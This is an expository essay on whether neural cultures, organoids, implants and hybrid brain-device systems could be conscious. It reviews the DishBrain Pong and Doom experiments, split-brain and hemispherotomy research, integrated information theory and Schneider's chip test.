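Engineers can already imitate a neuron's electrical behaviour quite well. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes an analogue circuit, built by Mahowald and Douglas in 1991, that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a cell from the cortex, though its voltage swings were roughly ten times as large. In 2019 Kamal Abu-Hassan, Alain Nogaret and colleagues fitted circuits to recordings from individual rat neurons, some from the hippocampus and some that control breathing. The circuits responded almost identically to the cells across a wide range of injected currents, and each used about 140 billionths of a watt.

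Such circuits reproduce a neuron's voltage, but Cao thinks a duplicate needs more than that. Other devices imitate some of the chemistry. In 2020 Keene and colleagues joined an organic electronic device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection, much as it can at a natural synapse. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* also describes a 2024 device that uses ions to imitate the way dendrites combine signals.

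In 2025 Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and colleagues reported an artificial neuron made with protein nanowires from bacteria. Its spikes measured about a tenth of a volt, close to those of a living neuron, and used a similar amount of energy. The team connected it to living heart cells, and it processed their signals in real time. The signals in that test went only from the cells to the device, whereas a replacement neuron would also have to send signals to other cells.

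In 2000 Attila Szücs, Allen Selverston and colleagues achieved two-way signalling in a much simpler nervous system, using the small group of neurons that produces a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. They connected cells whose rhythm had broken down to an electronic neuron that could both influence and respond to them, and the normal rhythm returned. The link was purely electrical, with no neurotransmitter passing from the device to the cells, so the missing chemistry made no difference to this one function.

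Scale is a separate problem. A large computer of this type, SpiNNaker2, has up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish's brain. These neurons are not connected to living tissue, but an artificial visual cortex would have to exchange signals with living cells at a huge number of points.

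## Living neurons grown on chips

Few people assume that loose cells in a dish are conscious. The question in Case E is whether growing and training them could make them conscious, whereas the question in gradual replacement is whether a person who is already conscious stays conscious.

Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, traces devices that use living neurons to Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse grew 25,000 rat neurons that learned to fly a simulated fighter jet.

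### How a culture plays Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented experiment, *DishBrain*, which was built around the arcade game Pong. Several of the researchers worked at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. They used cells from the cortex of mouse embryos and human neurons grown from stem cells derived from skin. Most chips held between 800,000 and a million cells, which formed a single layer and connected to one another. Mouse cells fired in synchronised bursts within about two weeks, while some human cultures took about ten weeks.

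The chip had some 26,000 electrodes. It could record from 1,024 of them at once, but the team stimulated the cells through only eight. The game worked like this:

1. The choice of electrode told the culture where the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the spikes in two "motor" regions. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
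3. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second.
4. After a miss, the electrodes pulsed at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the usual voltage. The ball then restarted in a random direction.

The feedback was based on Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. If the principle applies to a culture, its firing should change in ways that avoid the random pulses.

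In 20-minute sessions, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Three controls did not improve: chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any signals, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. The human cultures started worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was catching up, but they finished ahead of every control. In a further experiment, cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback did not improve. Cultures that received silence in place of the random pulses did not improve either, but they played better than the ones without feedback.

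The learning was modest, in that cultures seemed to start over at each session and the team found no robust improvement from day to day.

One explanation Kagan and colleagues suggest for the learning is that regular pulses stabilise the connections between neurons and irregular ones disrupt them. Connections could change in this way whether or not the cells felt anything unpleasant, so the learning is not evidence that they disliked the random pulses.

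### Doom and the software around the cells

Cortical Labs now sells a unit called the CL1. It can hold about 800,000 human neurons and keep them alive for up to six months, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports 120 units running in Melbourne and 20 in Singapore. In the newest demonstration, described in Nield's *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (2026), the company's neurons control a robot dog.

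In February 2026 the company posted a video of 200,000 neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The character explored corridors, fired at enemies and died often. Doom is much harder to encode than Pong, so the independent researcher Sean Cole used trainable software both to send signals to the neurons and to read their responses. Cole explains in *doom-neuron* that an encoder turns the game into pulses, setting their strength, frequency and location, and a decoder turns the resulting spikes into moves. A reinforcement learning program adjusts the software to earn more reward. Buntz (2026) points out in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that this program runs on an ordinary computer elsewhere, which raises the question of whether the cells are learning anything.

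Cole argues that they are. He found that a more elaborate decoder tended to start determining the moves itself, so for the video he used a simple one that only adds up weighted spikes. When he replaced the spikes with noise or silence, learning stopped. When he froze the encoder, the reward still improved. The hybrid also outperformed the algorithm alone, according to Scientific American.

These results suggest that the spikes mattered, but they do not establish that the cells learned. Software could improve the play by learning to use an unchanging culture as a relay. Freezing the encoder alone doesn't rule this out, because the decoder can still learn. Improvement with both frozen would be more convincing evidence that the cells learned.

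Buntz ran the software without any living cells. With the program's normal signal, 27% of episodes on the main computer passed a set score, compared with 7% when noise replaced the signal and 8% when there was no signal. Buntz takes this as evidence that the decoder doesn't ignore its input, but accepts that only a test with living cells could show that neurons learn. The result also weakens part of Cole's case, because replacing the signal made performance worse even though there were no neurons to learn. A similar drop with real neurons is therefore poor evidence that they had learned.

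### The argument over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues called their Pong cultures sentient, which they defined as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers, including Balci and Ben Hamed, replied in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), challenging the claim that the cells displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre had already described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

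Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. In work on the free energy principle, "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings that don't imply a mind in the everyday sense. Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers include glossaries.

A glossary would help, but this definition is so broad that a thermostat that learns a household's routine arguably meets it. Most readers take "sentient" to mean able to feel. The Pong experiment measured rallies and spikes, which don't show that a culture feels anything. Kagan has since warned against saying that the neurons enjoy Doom, and told Scientific American that the system is not "even as complex as an insect".

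The Doom culture has about as many neurons as a fruit fly. Tait, in *Artificial Biological Intelligence*, uses the larger figure of 800,000 neurons to place it between a cockroach and a gecko, and thinks such chips could already be conscious. But neuron count alone proves little about consciousness, as the cerebellum shows. A fly's neurons also form specialised regions connected to its eyes, wings and legs, whereas a culture's neurons connect largely as they happen to grow.

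### Is living tissue enough?

A biological naturalist who cares mainly about material should take a neural culture more seriously than any computer. Its neurons communicate through real synapses, so Block's candidate process occurs throughout the dish. Schneider, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, counts neural cultures as serious candidates because they share the brain's material and some of its organising principles. She writes that such systems "exhibit at least a basic level of consciousness", but elsewhere puts them in a "Grey Zone" of uncertain cases. The more cautious claim is easier to defend, since the same chemistry continues when a generalised seizure makes someone unconscious.

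Tait predicts that people who deny consciousness to computers will also deny it to neuron chips by demanding a body, an evolutionary history or something else the chips lack. He calls this special pleading. The charge would be fair against someone who had said that living neurons were enough. But Seth treats life as necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, and Godfrey-Smith requires particular patterns of activity, so neither has to invent a new condition to exclude neuron chips. They could answer Tait better by saying in advance what a neuron chip would have to do to qualify as conscious.

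The difficulty for theories based on life is that the cells maintain themselves but the culture as a whole does not. Kagan and colleagues kept the dish at 36°C and replaced half its fluid every two days, and the CL1 has a built-in life-support system. The Pong cultures could not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, probably because the dish warmed up and fluid evaporated, and nothing they did in the game could correct either problem. They also received the same nutrients however well they played. Bishop and Nasuto would therefore exclude such a culture, and on Seth's account it lacks the brain's task of regulating a body.

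Suppose an engineer let the culture's firing control the pump that feeds it, so that the wrong pattern would starve the cells. The culture would then help to keep itself alive. It seems odd that a wire and a few lines of code could determine whether the culture has any experience. A defender of Seth could answer that the wire would matter only if the neurons began to organise their activity around it.

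Klatzmann and Doerig would ask what self-maintenance enables a system to do and how that affects conscious processing. Researchers could compare cultures that control their pumps with cultures that don't, to see whether control gives them a new ability. A theorist who thought self-maintenance mattered even without observable consequences would hold the untestable kind of view that Klatzmann and Doerig call Type A.

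Other theories require particular brain dynamics. Godfrey-Smith looks for large-scale rhythms as well as connections between particular neurons, and cultures have synapses and synchronised bursts. In the Pong experiment, firing became less orderly after the random pulses, so outside signals could disturb the culture's wider activity. But synchrony is also common in seizures, and Kagan and colleagues describe the culture's structure as extremely simple compared with even a small animal's brain. Milinkovic and Aru could accept that the cells combine spikes with continuous voltages and electric fields, as brains do. They could still ask whether the activity of single cells and the activity of the whole culture depend on each other as they do in a waking brain.

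### The same controller in silicon

For a functionalist, being alive does not in itself make the culture more likely to be conscious. To play Pong, the culture needs to turn signals at eight electrodes into upward or downward movements and to change a little with feedback. A short computer program could do this. If the program has no experience, playing Pong gives no reason to think that the culture has any. Kagan similarly likens asking whether neurons enjoy Doom to asking whether a computer likes its reward function.

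But the culture does more than the game uses. Hundreds of thousands of cells affect one another, and Pong is only one description of what happens at some of the electrodes. With different labels, the same pulses and spikes could represent a different game. A functionalist who accepts Ma and Kanai's demand for organisation that doesn't depend on an observer should therefore study how the cells interact, regardless of the game. At that level of detail, a short Pong program isn't equivalent to the culture. A silicon equivalent would need parts that correspond to the neurons and affect one another in the same way.

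Even this more complicated system would not obviously satisfy a functionalist theory. Nothing in the Pong results suggests that the culture has specialised processes sharing information through a workspace, or that it represents its own states. If later cultures develop such organisation, a functionalist should take more seriously the possibility that they are conscious, and should do the same for any silicon system organised in the same way.

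### Brain organoids

A brain organoid is three-dimensional neural tissue grown from stem cells, so it can resemble part of a developing brain more closely than a flat culture does. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid* describes organoids whose electrical activity resembles an EEG, a recording taken from the scalp. Tangermann (2026) reports in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* that scientists have kept some organoids alive for five years. Feng Guo and colleagues have used organoids for computing in a system called Brainoware.

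UCLA Health's *Stem cell-derived brain models offer a new window into how anesthesia works* reports that assembloids, which researchers make by joining organoids, can reproduce the characteristic electrical changes of general anaesthesia. It seems more likely that these changes can happen in tissue that was never conscious than that the assembloids had some consciousness to lose. If so, a pattern that helps doctors judge a patient's state may reveal little about whether an organoid has experiences.

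### Islands of awareness

In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether brain tissue could be conscious without any contact with the senses or muscles. They called this possibility an "island of awareness". Organoids are one candidate. Another is the cortex isolated by a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious and can describe her experiences, but the isolated cortex cannot contribute to anything she says.

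*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2025) compared EEGs recorded while ten children were awake, before and after surgery that disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and a large part of one in the other three. Between seven months and three years after surgery, the isolated cortex produced strong slow waves, at fewer than two cycles per second.

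The team also measured how steeply signal strength fell from slow to fast frequencies. This slope is usually steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex's slope was between those of the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the other hemisphere's remained closest to that of wakefulness. The hemispheres had lost their connections to each other, but only the isolated one had also lost input from deeper structures such as the brainstem and thalamus, so the loss of that input is the likely cause of the slow waves.

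Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. Their caution is reasonable. In one large survey they cite, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience only about 70% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of wakeful activity.

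Brain scans are more ambiguous. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children, and a classifier matched their isolated hemispheres to patients with minimal consciousness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, examined eight isolated hemispheres and still found coordinated activity in the default-mode network, a set of areas that is more active when people daydream or remember. They consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The scans are therefore compatible with the EEG results.

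If the isolated cortex is unconscious, living human neurons are not enough for experience, even with a blood supply, natural chemistry and much of their normal wiring. That would count against a theory on which the right tissue is sufficient, but not against one that also requires the right dynamics. It would not favour functionalism over biology either, because slow waves reflect moments when many neurons stop firing at the same time, which interrupts the complex interactions that a functionalist might also consider necessary.

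The comparison with isolated hemispheres gives some reason to doubt that present cultures are conscious. The cultures also lack a brainstem and thalamus, and they never had the cortex's normal layout or its history in a body. Slices of cortex in a dish also tend to produce slow waves, and in animal experiments smaller isolated pieces have longer silent periods. But the Pong cultures received regular stimulation, while the isolated hemispheres received almost no outside signals, so the two may not end up in the same state.

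## Whether a person and a device form one conscious subject

A child who has had a hemispherotomy has a disconnected piece of living cortex inside her skull. It is part of her body, but nothing in it seems to enter her experience. Conversely, a manufactured implant could be part of the conscious subject. Deciding either case requires a rule for what counts as part of a conscious subject.

### The organism, the workspace and the notebook

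The simplest rule is that a subject ends where the organism ends. This excludes every electronic implant, however well it works, and suits a biological naturalist who thinks consciousness belongs to whole living things. But the child's isolated cortex is part of the organism and apparently not part of the subject. A graft of neurons grown from a patient's own cells would also be part of the organism once it had healed, even if no synapse connected it to her brain. The rule therefore determines which parts could take part in experience, but not which ones do.

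Global workspace theory suggests that a subject consists of the processes that share one broadcast. Two people in conversation exchange a lot of information, but they remain separate subjects because the speaker has to put a thought into words and the listener has to hear the words and broadcast them again in her own brain. A device with its own workspace would likewise remain a second subject as long as it and the user only exchanged messages. They would become one subject if anything selected in either was immediately available to both. Availability comes in degrees, so this rule may give no sharp answer.

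In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a less strict rule for what counts as part of the mind in general. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can easily consult it and trusts what he finds. T15's speech decoder is reliable and available, but he checks what it writes and often corrects it.

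Neither Clark nor Chalmers thinks the argument extends easily to consciousness. A belief can go unused for years, so it hardly matters that Otto takes a few seconds to find the address, whereas an experience is happening now. Clark argued in 2009 that the machinery of consciousness is probably still in the head, because it may depend on very fast, dense exchanges that the body and the outside world would slow down and blur. Chalmers has argued that conscious information is directly available for controlling what a person does, whereas Otto first has to read the address.

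Both reasons count against T15's decoder, since he reads its output on a screen, but they count less against an implant that bypasses the senses. The memory prosthesis already delivers its pulses directly to the hippocampus, and a successor with far more electrodes might be fast and dense enough to satisfy Clark.

### Φ and the exclusion rule

IIT has a stricter rule, based on comparing values of Φ. To find Φ for a set of neurons, a theorist works out how the present state of each neuron, and of each combination of neurons, limits what the set could have been doing a moment ago and could do next. She then looks for the way of dividing the set in two that changes these limits the least when the influence of one part on the other is ignored. If some division changes nothing, Φ is zero and the set is two separate things.

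Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain have some Φ, so without a further rule each brain would contain many conscious subjects. IIT therefore adds the exclusion postulate, under which only the set with the highest Φ among overlapping sets is conscious. Tononi and Koch call this set a complex.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Connection | Φ of brain | Φ of chip | Φ of pair | Conscious subjects |
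|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 2 | 9 | The brain, and perhaps the chip |
| Strong | 10 | 2 | 11 | The pair only |

Suppose that, under integrated information theory, a brain has a Φ of 10 and a chip has a Φ of 2. If they are weakly connected and the pair's Φ is below 10, the pair is not a subject, because it contains a brain with a higher Φ. The chip could still have a little experience of its own, because it doesn't overlap with the brain. If they are strongly connected and the pair's Φ is 11, there is one joint subject and the brain's separate experience ceases. The pair's Φ has to exceed that of each part, but not their sum. A real calculation would also have to compare every mixed set, such as the chip plus the visual cortex, and nobody can do that for a system as large as a brain.

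The end of the brain's separate experience need not resemble death, because the joint subject might have nearly all the experiences the brain had, with a small addition from the chip. Whether the original person has survived is a question about personal identity, which Φ doesn't settle. It is odder that the change is so abrupt. If an engineer strengthened a few connections and raised the pair's Φ from 9.9 to 10.1, one subject would replace another, although the user's behaviour might hardly change.

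Tononi and Koch use exclusion to explain why two people talking do not form a third mind. The conversation gives the pair some Φ, but much less than either brain has. In a simplified model, five small groups each have a Φ of 0.19, while the larger system that contains them all has 0.03.

Proponents of IIT defend the exclusion postulate by arguing that every experience is definite, with exactly the contents it has, and that counting the same causes in several overlapping subjects would multiply entities unnecessarily. But my experience could be definite even if a larger subject that included my brain also had a definite experience. An earlier version of IIT did not include the postulate. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi 2004) modelled a divided brain in which each hemisphere formed a complex, while a third complex with a much lower Φ included both hemispheres and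 a deeper structure that sent them input. The exclusion postulate now rules out this third complex.

### Relying on a digital chip

Tononi and Koch suspect that a conventional computer divides into many tiny complexes, each with very little Φ. A component of a digital circuit exchanges signals directly with only a few others, while a neuron in the cortex typically has thousands of synapses. The components also probably affect one another most strongly over a single tick of the computer's clock, which is far shorter than the tenth of a second or so that an experience seems to take.

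Two of the working implants fail IIT's test for another reason. Every part of a complex must both affect the rest and be affected by it, but T15's decoder only receives signals from his brain, and the visual-cortex stimulator only sends signals to the brain. The memory prosthesis does both, forming a loop with the brain. But according to Tononi and Koch, a loop that leaves the main complex and returns to it can remain outside the complex, even though it influences what the person experiences.

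According to IIT, a user can depend on a digital chip as she depends on her retina, without any loss to her consciousness. But in case D, the chip replaces cortex that may have belonged to the main complex. If it did, she would lose whatever that tissue contributed to her experience, yet she would still describe her experience as before.

IIT also seems to imply, more strangely, that someone who acts like one person might be two subjects. Suppose a surgeon cut the fibres between a woman's hemispheres and a digital processor carried all their signals across. She would behave as she always had. But theorists hold everything outside a set fixed when they calculate its Φ, so if the processor is not part of the complex, the influence that passes through it doesn't count. Giving each fibre its own simple relay might avoid the split into two subjects, because the relays could then belong to the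 complex.

Tononi and Koch allow that some artificial parts could belong to a conscious subject. They suggest connecting a person's brain to a neuromorphic circuit, whose wiring imitates neurons, and predict that her experience will change if and only if the circuit joins her main complex. Masataka Watanabe has proposed a more ambitious test with an entire artificial hemisphere.

### Divided brains

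The corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, is the closest natural equivalent to a very large interface. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, each hemisphere still receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, but usually only the left can produce speech.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a classic demonstration. A patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says he saw "dog", but his left hand draws a fire, and he never combines the two words into "hot dog". In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, Koch describes a neurologist asking a woman how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached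 over and pushed them down. Koch concludes that there are "two conscious minds in one skull".

Yet such patients usually behave normally and report feeling unchanged. In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could not compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field. But they could report where an object was and identify it well above chance on either side, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. These results also held when they were confident of having seen the object. The team concluded that the operation divides perception without creating a second perceiver.

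De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who came from both sides of the dispute, reviewed the evidence together in *Split-Brain*. They list several ways information might still pass between the hemispheres. Deeper connections survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. In that case, two subjects could look like one because they had learned to cooperate. The researchers found the evidence insufficient to say whether there are one or two subjects, and they took seriously the possibility of two who share only some of their experiences.

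It also proposed a test in which a patient would choose freely among four options by imagining something different for each, while a scanner decoded the choice from each hemisphere. If the hemispheres were two independent subjects, their choices should often differ. But if the choices always matched, that might only mean that the surviving connections had carried a choice from one hemisphere to the other.

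Bekir and colleagues tested three newer patients with complete cuts. When someone touched one woman's finger, she correctly pointed to the spot with the thumb of the same hand in all 26 trials. When she had to show the matching spot on her other hand, she was right in 4 trials out of 30, no better than guessing. She insisted that she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand perfectly with its thumb.

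A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum at the back, because his surgeon had stopped early for safety. He scored 10 out of 10 in both versions of the touch test and showed no sign of disconnection in any other test. Brain scans were consistent with these results. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found coordinated activity across the hemispheres in patients with a remnant this small, and widespread disruption after complete cuts.

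The disagreement continued at a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller reported that some of the newer patients had repeated Pinto's task with eye tracking and shown no unified control. Edward de Haan still cited the earlier patients to argue that a divided brain need not contain two independent agents.

All these tests measure whether information crosses, not how many subjects there are. A workspace theorist can infer the number of subjects from this more easily than most, because she thinks a subject is a system in which information is widely available. Recurrent processing theory, which ties experience to feedback within the brain's sensory areas, separates consciousness from report. De Haan and colleagues explain that, on this theory, a single subject could experience both halves of a scene without being able to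 combine or describe them. They point out that when healthy people track moving objects on both sides, each hemisphere follows the objects in its own half of the scene, yet the person seems to see them all.

IIT predicts more specifically that if a surgeon gradually weakened the corpus callosum, one mind would suddenly become two when the Φ of the whole brain fell below that of each hemisphere. Koch told the symposium that the new patients support this. BT's unity is consistent with such a threshold, but does not show that the change is sudden. He is a single case, and some earlier patients with similar remnants had partial disconnections within months of their operations. BT was tested about six years after surgery, so his brain may have slowly rerouted its signals. Nobody has calculated his Φ, and a workspace theorist could equally explain his unity by saying that the remnant lets one broadcast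 reach both hemispheres.

### The surviving hemisphere

Some people lose a hemisphere altogether and remain conscious. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, uses such cases to argue that each of us already contains several minds:

1. A person can be conscious with only one working hemisphere.
2. Whether something is conscious depends on its own internal physical properties, and not on what it is connected to.
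3. The surviving hemisphere had the relevant properties before the other one was lost.
4. So it was already conscious then, in addition to the whole brain.

The same reasoning applies to the other hemisphere, which gives an ordinary person at least three minds. People can also survive the loss of smaller regions, so Blackmon thinks there are many more. He also cites evidence from the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere, or more often part of one, for a few minutes while the patient answers questions using the other.

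IIT rejects the second premise, because exclusion makes a hemisphere's status depend on its connections. If a strong connection to the chip left the brain's internal properties unchanged, Blackmon's principle implies that the brain's own subject would continue alongside any joint one, while exclusion implies that it would cease to exist.

The third premise is also open to doubt. Each hemisphere constantly receives signals from the other, so losing them changes its activity, and that change might make it a separate subject. But rejecting Blackmon's conclusion also raises a difficulty. On IIT, anaesthetising someone's left hemisphere could create a right-hemisphere subject who did not exist a minute earlier, which is not obviously easier to believe than that the subject was there all along.

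### Joined brains

Christof Koch would like to do the reverse of a split-brain operation and connect two brains. In a 2025 debate, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*, he imagined using something like Neuralink to add 200 million fibres between his brain and that of his opponent, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor. At first he would see what Egnor saw. Beyond some threshold, "your mind and my mind will merge", leaving one mind with four hemispheres and two mouths. In a passage quoted by GeekWire, Koch describes the merger as the death of both people and the birth of an "amalgamated über-mind".

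Egnor replied that nature had already joined two brains, those of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins whose heads are fused. Brain images show a thin line of tissue between their brains, which their neurosurgeon called a thalamic bridge, according to The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind*. The thalamus passes sensory signals to the cortex. When the twins were babies, their parents noticed that a pacifier in one girl's mouth stopped the other from crying, as The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* reports. Egnor said that the twins can see through each other's eyes and feel touches on each other's skin, but have distinct personalities.

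Much of what the public knows about these abilities comes from the family and from journalists. Koch said in the debate that the twins "haven't been studied" because their parents keep scientists away. Images of the bridge do not show which signals cross it. A baby who stops crying when her sister gets a pacifier may have felt the pacifier or only been soothed by her sister's calm.

Even if each girl does feel what touches the other, each may have her own experience of the touch, because the bridge carries a signal to both brains. Or a single experience may belong to both girls. *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) argues that they most likely do share experiences, because the brain processes particular contents locally, but accepts that practical experiments cannot show this directly. If two people can share a single experience while remaining distinct, exclusion is false, since it does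 not allow subjects to overlap.

Koch replied to Egnor that he would not expect the twins' minds to have merged, because the bridge connects their thalami and each girl still has her own pair of cortical hemispheres. If the family's reports are accurate, a link between brains can transmit sensations of sight and touch while the two remain separate people who disagree and sometimes fight. A person and a conscious device might likewise remain two subjects, even if an implant gave the person a rich stream of information from the device.

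### Fibres and electrodes

Koch puts the number of fibres in the corpus callosum at 200 million. Fernandez (2025) quotes Miller's figure of 250 million in *New findings in split-brain science*. T15 has 256 electrodes, and the third participant in the ICVP vision project has 544. Even by Koch's lower count, the corpus callosum has about 370,000 fibres for every electrode in the larger implant.

BT's remnant may be a fairer comparison, since it was apparently enough to keep his hemispheres working together. The corpus callosum is roughly ten centimetres long, so if its fibres were evenly spread, one centimetre would contain about 20 million, or about 37,000 times the number of electrodes. An electrode is not equivalent to a fibre, because it can record from several neurons or excite many at once, while a fibre carries one neuron's spikes in one direction. But even if each electrode were equivalent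 to a hundred fibres, the remnant would still have about 370 times the capacity of the electrodes. Miller asks whether unified experience requires some critical number of fibres, but the answer is unknown.

Under IIT, a brain and a present implant could form one conscious subject only if the pair had a higher Φ than the brain has alone, which is very unlikely with so few connections. Even 200 million channels would not be enough if the device were a conventional chip, because they would connect the brain to a large number of tiny complexes. Clark's doubt about extended consciousness also concerns the speed and density of the connection, though he sets no threshold.

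The number of connections between brain and device matters less to workspace theorists. A person is conscious of only a little at any moment, so a modest number of well-placed connections might let a device take part in the workspace's broadcast, while millions of connections to the early visual areas might only supply it with input. The number matters even less on recurrent processing theory, because a mind can supposedly be unified without integrating its information. But defenders of that theory then need another reason why two strangers, who also don't integrate their information, are not one subject.

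According to most biological theories, what matters is what the device is and how it connects to the brain, so more electrodes alone would not satisfy Seth or Block. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the number of electrodes could matter indirectly. But the brain and device might need fewer connections than the corpus callosum has to share a rhythm, since even weakly linked oscillators can synchronize, as two pendulum clocks on the same beam sometimes do.

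## Tests and what each position could learn from them

Theorists disagree about what would make a device part of someone's consciousness, so several researchers have looked for a test that can be used before anyone knows which theory is right. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call such a test neutral and point out that neutrality comes in degrees. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, is neutral about what is inside the machine, so anyone who thinks the inside matters has no reason to accept the result. Hybrids seem to offer a better test, because a human user can say what she experiences.

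### Schneider's chip test

Susan Schneider suggests a procedure in which doctors temporarily suppress a small region of a volunteer's brain while a silicon chip does that region's work. The volunteer introspects, checking whether any of her experience is missing. If she notices a loss, she reports it and the doctors stop. Otherwise they go on to the next region, until the whole brain is silicon.

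Schneider gives two reasons why silicon might fail. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter to life, so they might matter to consciousness too. People also do many complicated things unconsciously, such as working out an object's shape from the light reaching the eye, and a brain made of chips might do everything unconsciously. She treats a pass as good evidence that silicon can support consciousness, but a single failure as only weak evidence against it.

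The original person is *r*₀, the person after one replacement is *r*₁, and so on up to *r*ₙ, whose brain is entirely artificial. Schneider doesn't trust *r*ₙ's claim to still be conscious, because a system without experience might say the same. But she does trust the reports along the way, because losing one small part is unlikely to end all consciousness, so the person should still be conscious and able to notice what is missing. The chips therefore have to be smaller than any region that a theory treats as the basis of consciousness.

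Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that the late stages are very similar to *r*ₙ. If Schneider distrusts *r*ₙ, she needs a reason to trust the people just before *r*ₙ. The slow pace of the change doesn't provide one, since people can become mistaken gradually. It would help if any loss of consciousness were sure to happen early, while the volunteer was still mostly biological, but they see no reason to assume that.

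Nor does it help to claim that introspection is never wrong. Infallibilists about introspection think that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, so nobody can introspect an experience she doesn't have. Fallibilists think that introspection gathers information about the mind and sometimes makes mistakes. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test is in trouble on both views:

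| | Sceptics about artificial consciousness | Optimists about artificial consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibilists about introspection | Should doubt whether people at the intermediate stages introspect at all | Already believe that *r*ₙ is conscious |
| Fallibilists about introspection | Should doubt whether people at the intermediate stages introspect reliably | Already believe that *r*ₙ is conscious |

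Only the sceptics need the test, and their reasons for needing it are also reasons to distrust the volunteer.

Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with a simplified model of the brain. An introspection module queries regions A, B and C and uses their responses to determine whether an experience is present. Region B normally supports the feeling of thirst. A chip replaces B and sends the other regions the signals B would have sent, including its response to the module. After careful introspection, the volunteer concludes that she still feels thirsty. Someone who expected silicon to support experience will believe her, but someone who didn't should suspect that the chip has produced the judgement but not the feeling of thirst.

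Schneider recognises that engineers could build "sham" chips to fake such signals, though she thinks this would be difficult and unlikely. But a chip built by honest engineers could produce the same signals, because any chip that copies what a region does will also copy its replies.

She could answer that real chips will never match brain tissue in fine detail, so a region's output might change if its contribution to experience disappeared. Engineers could then make the test more informative by fitting the chip only to the region's other work, such as making a dehydrated person drink. If the volunteer still reported thirst, the engineers would know that they hadn't simply copied the report. But the two jobs may be impossible to separate in a real brain.

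Schneider and Edwin Turner take a similar precaution in their AI Consciousness Test, a set of questions for a computer about ideas such as surviving the deletion of its program. The computer's developers keep it from learning much about consciousness, so that it can't repeat what people have said. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) warns that a language model might pass anyway, because these models are good at spelling out connections that are implicit in words. The precaution can't work with a hybrid. T15, for example, already knows how people talk about consciousness, and he chooses what to say through his decoder.

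The chip test still has some value for people with more specific doubts. Udell and Schwitzgebel mention proponents of IIT, who care about how a system's parts are connected. An artificial copy of a whole brain, made in one step, might behave correctly but have a very different internal layout. Replacing small parts one at a time makes this less likely, because each chip has to work with its neighbours as the tissue did. Passing the test would still not reveal the layout inside each chip, which is the basis of IIT's objection to conventional chips.

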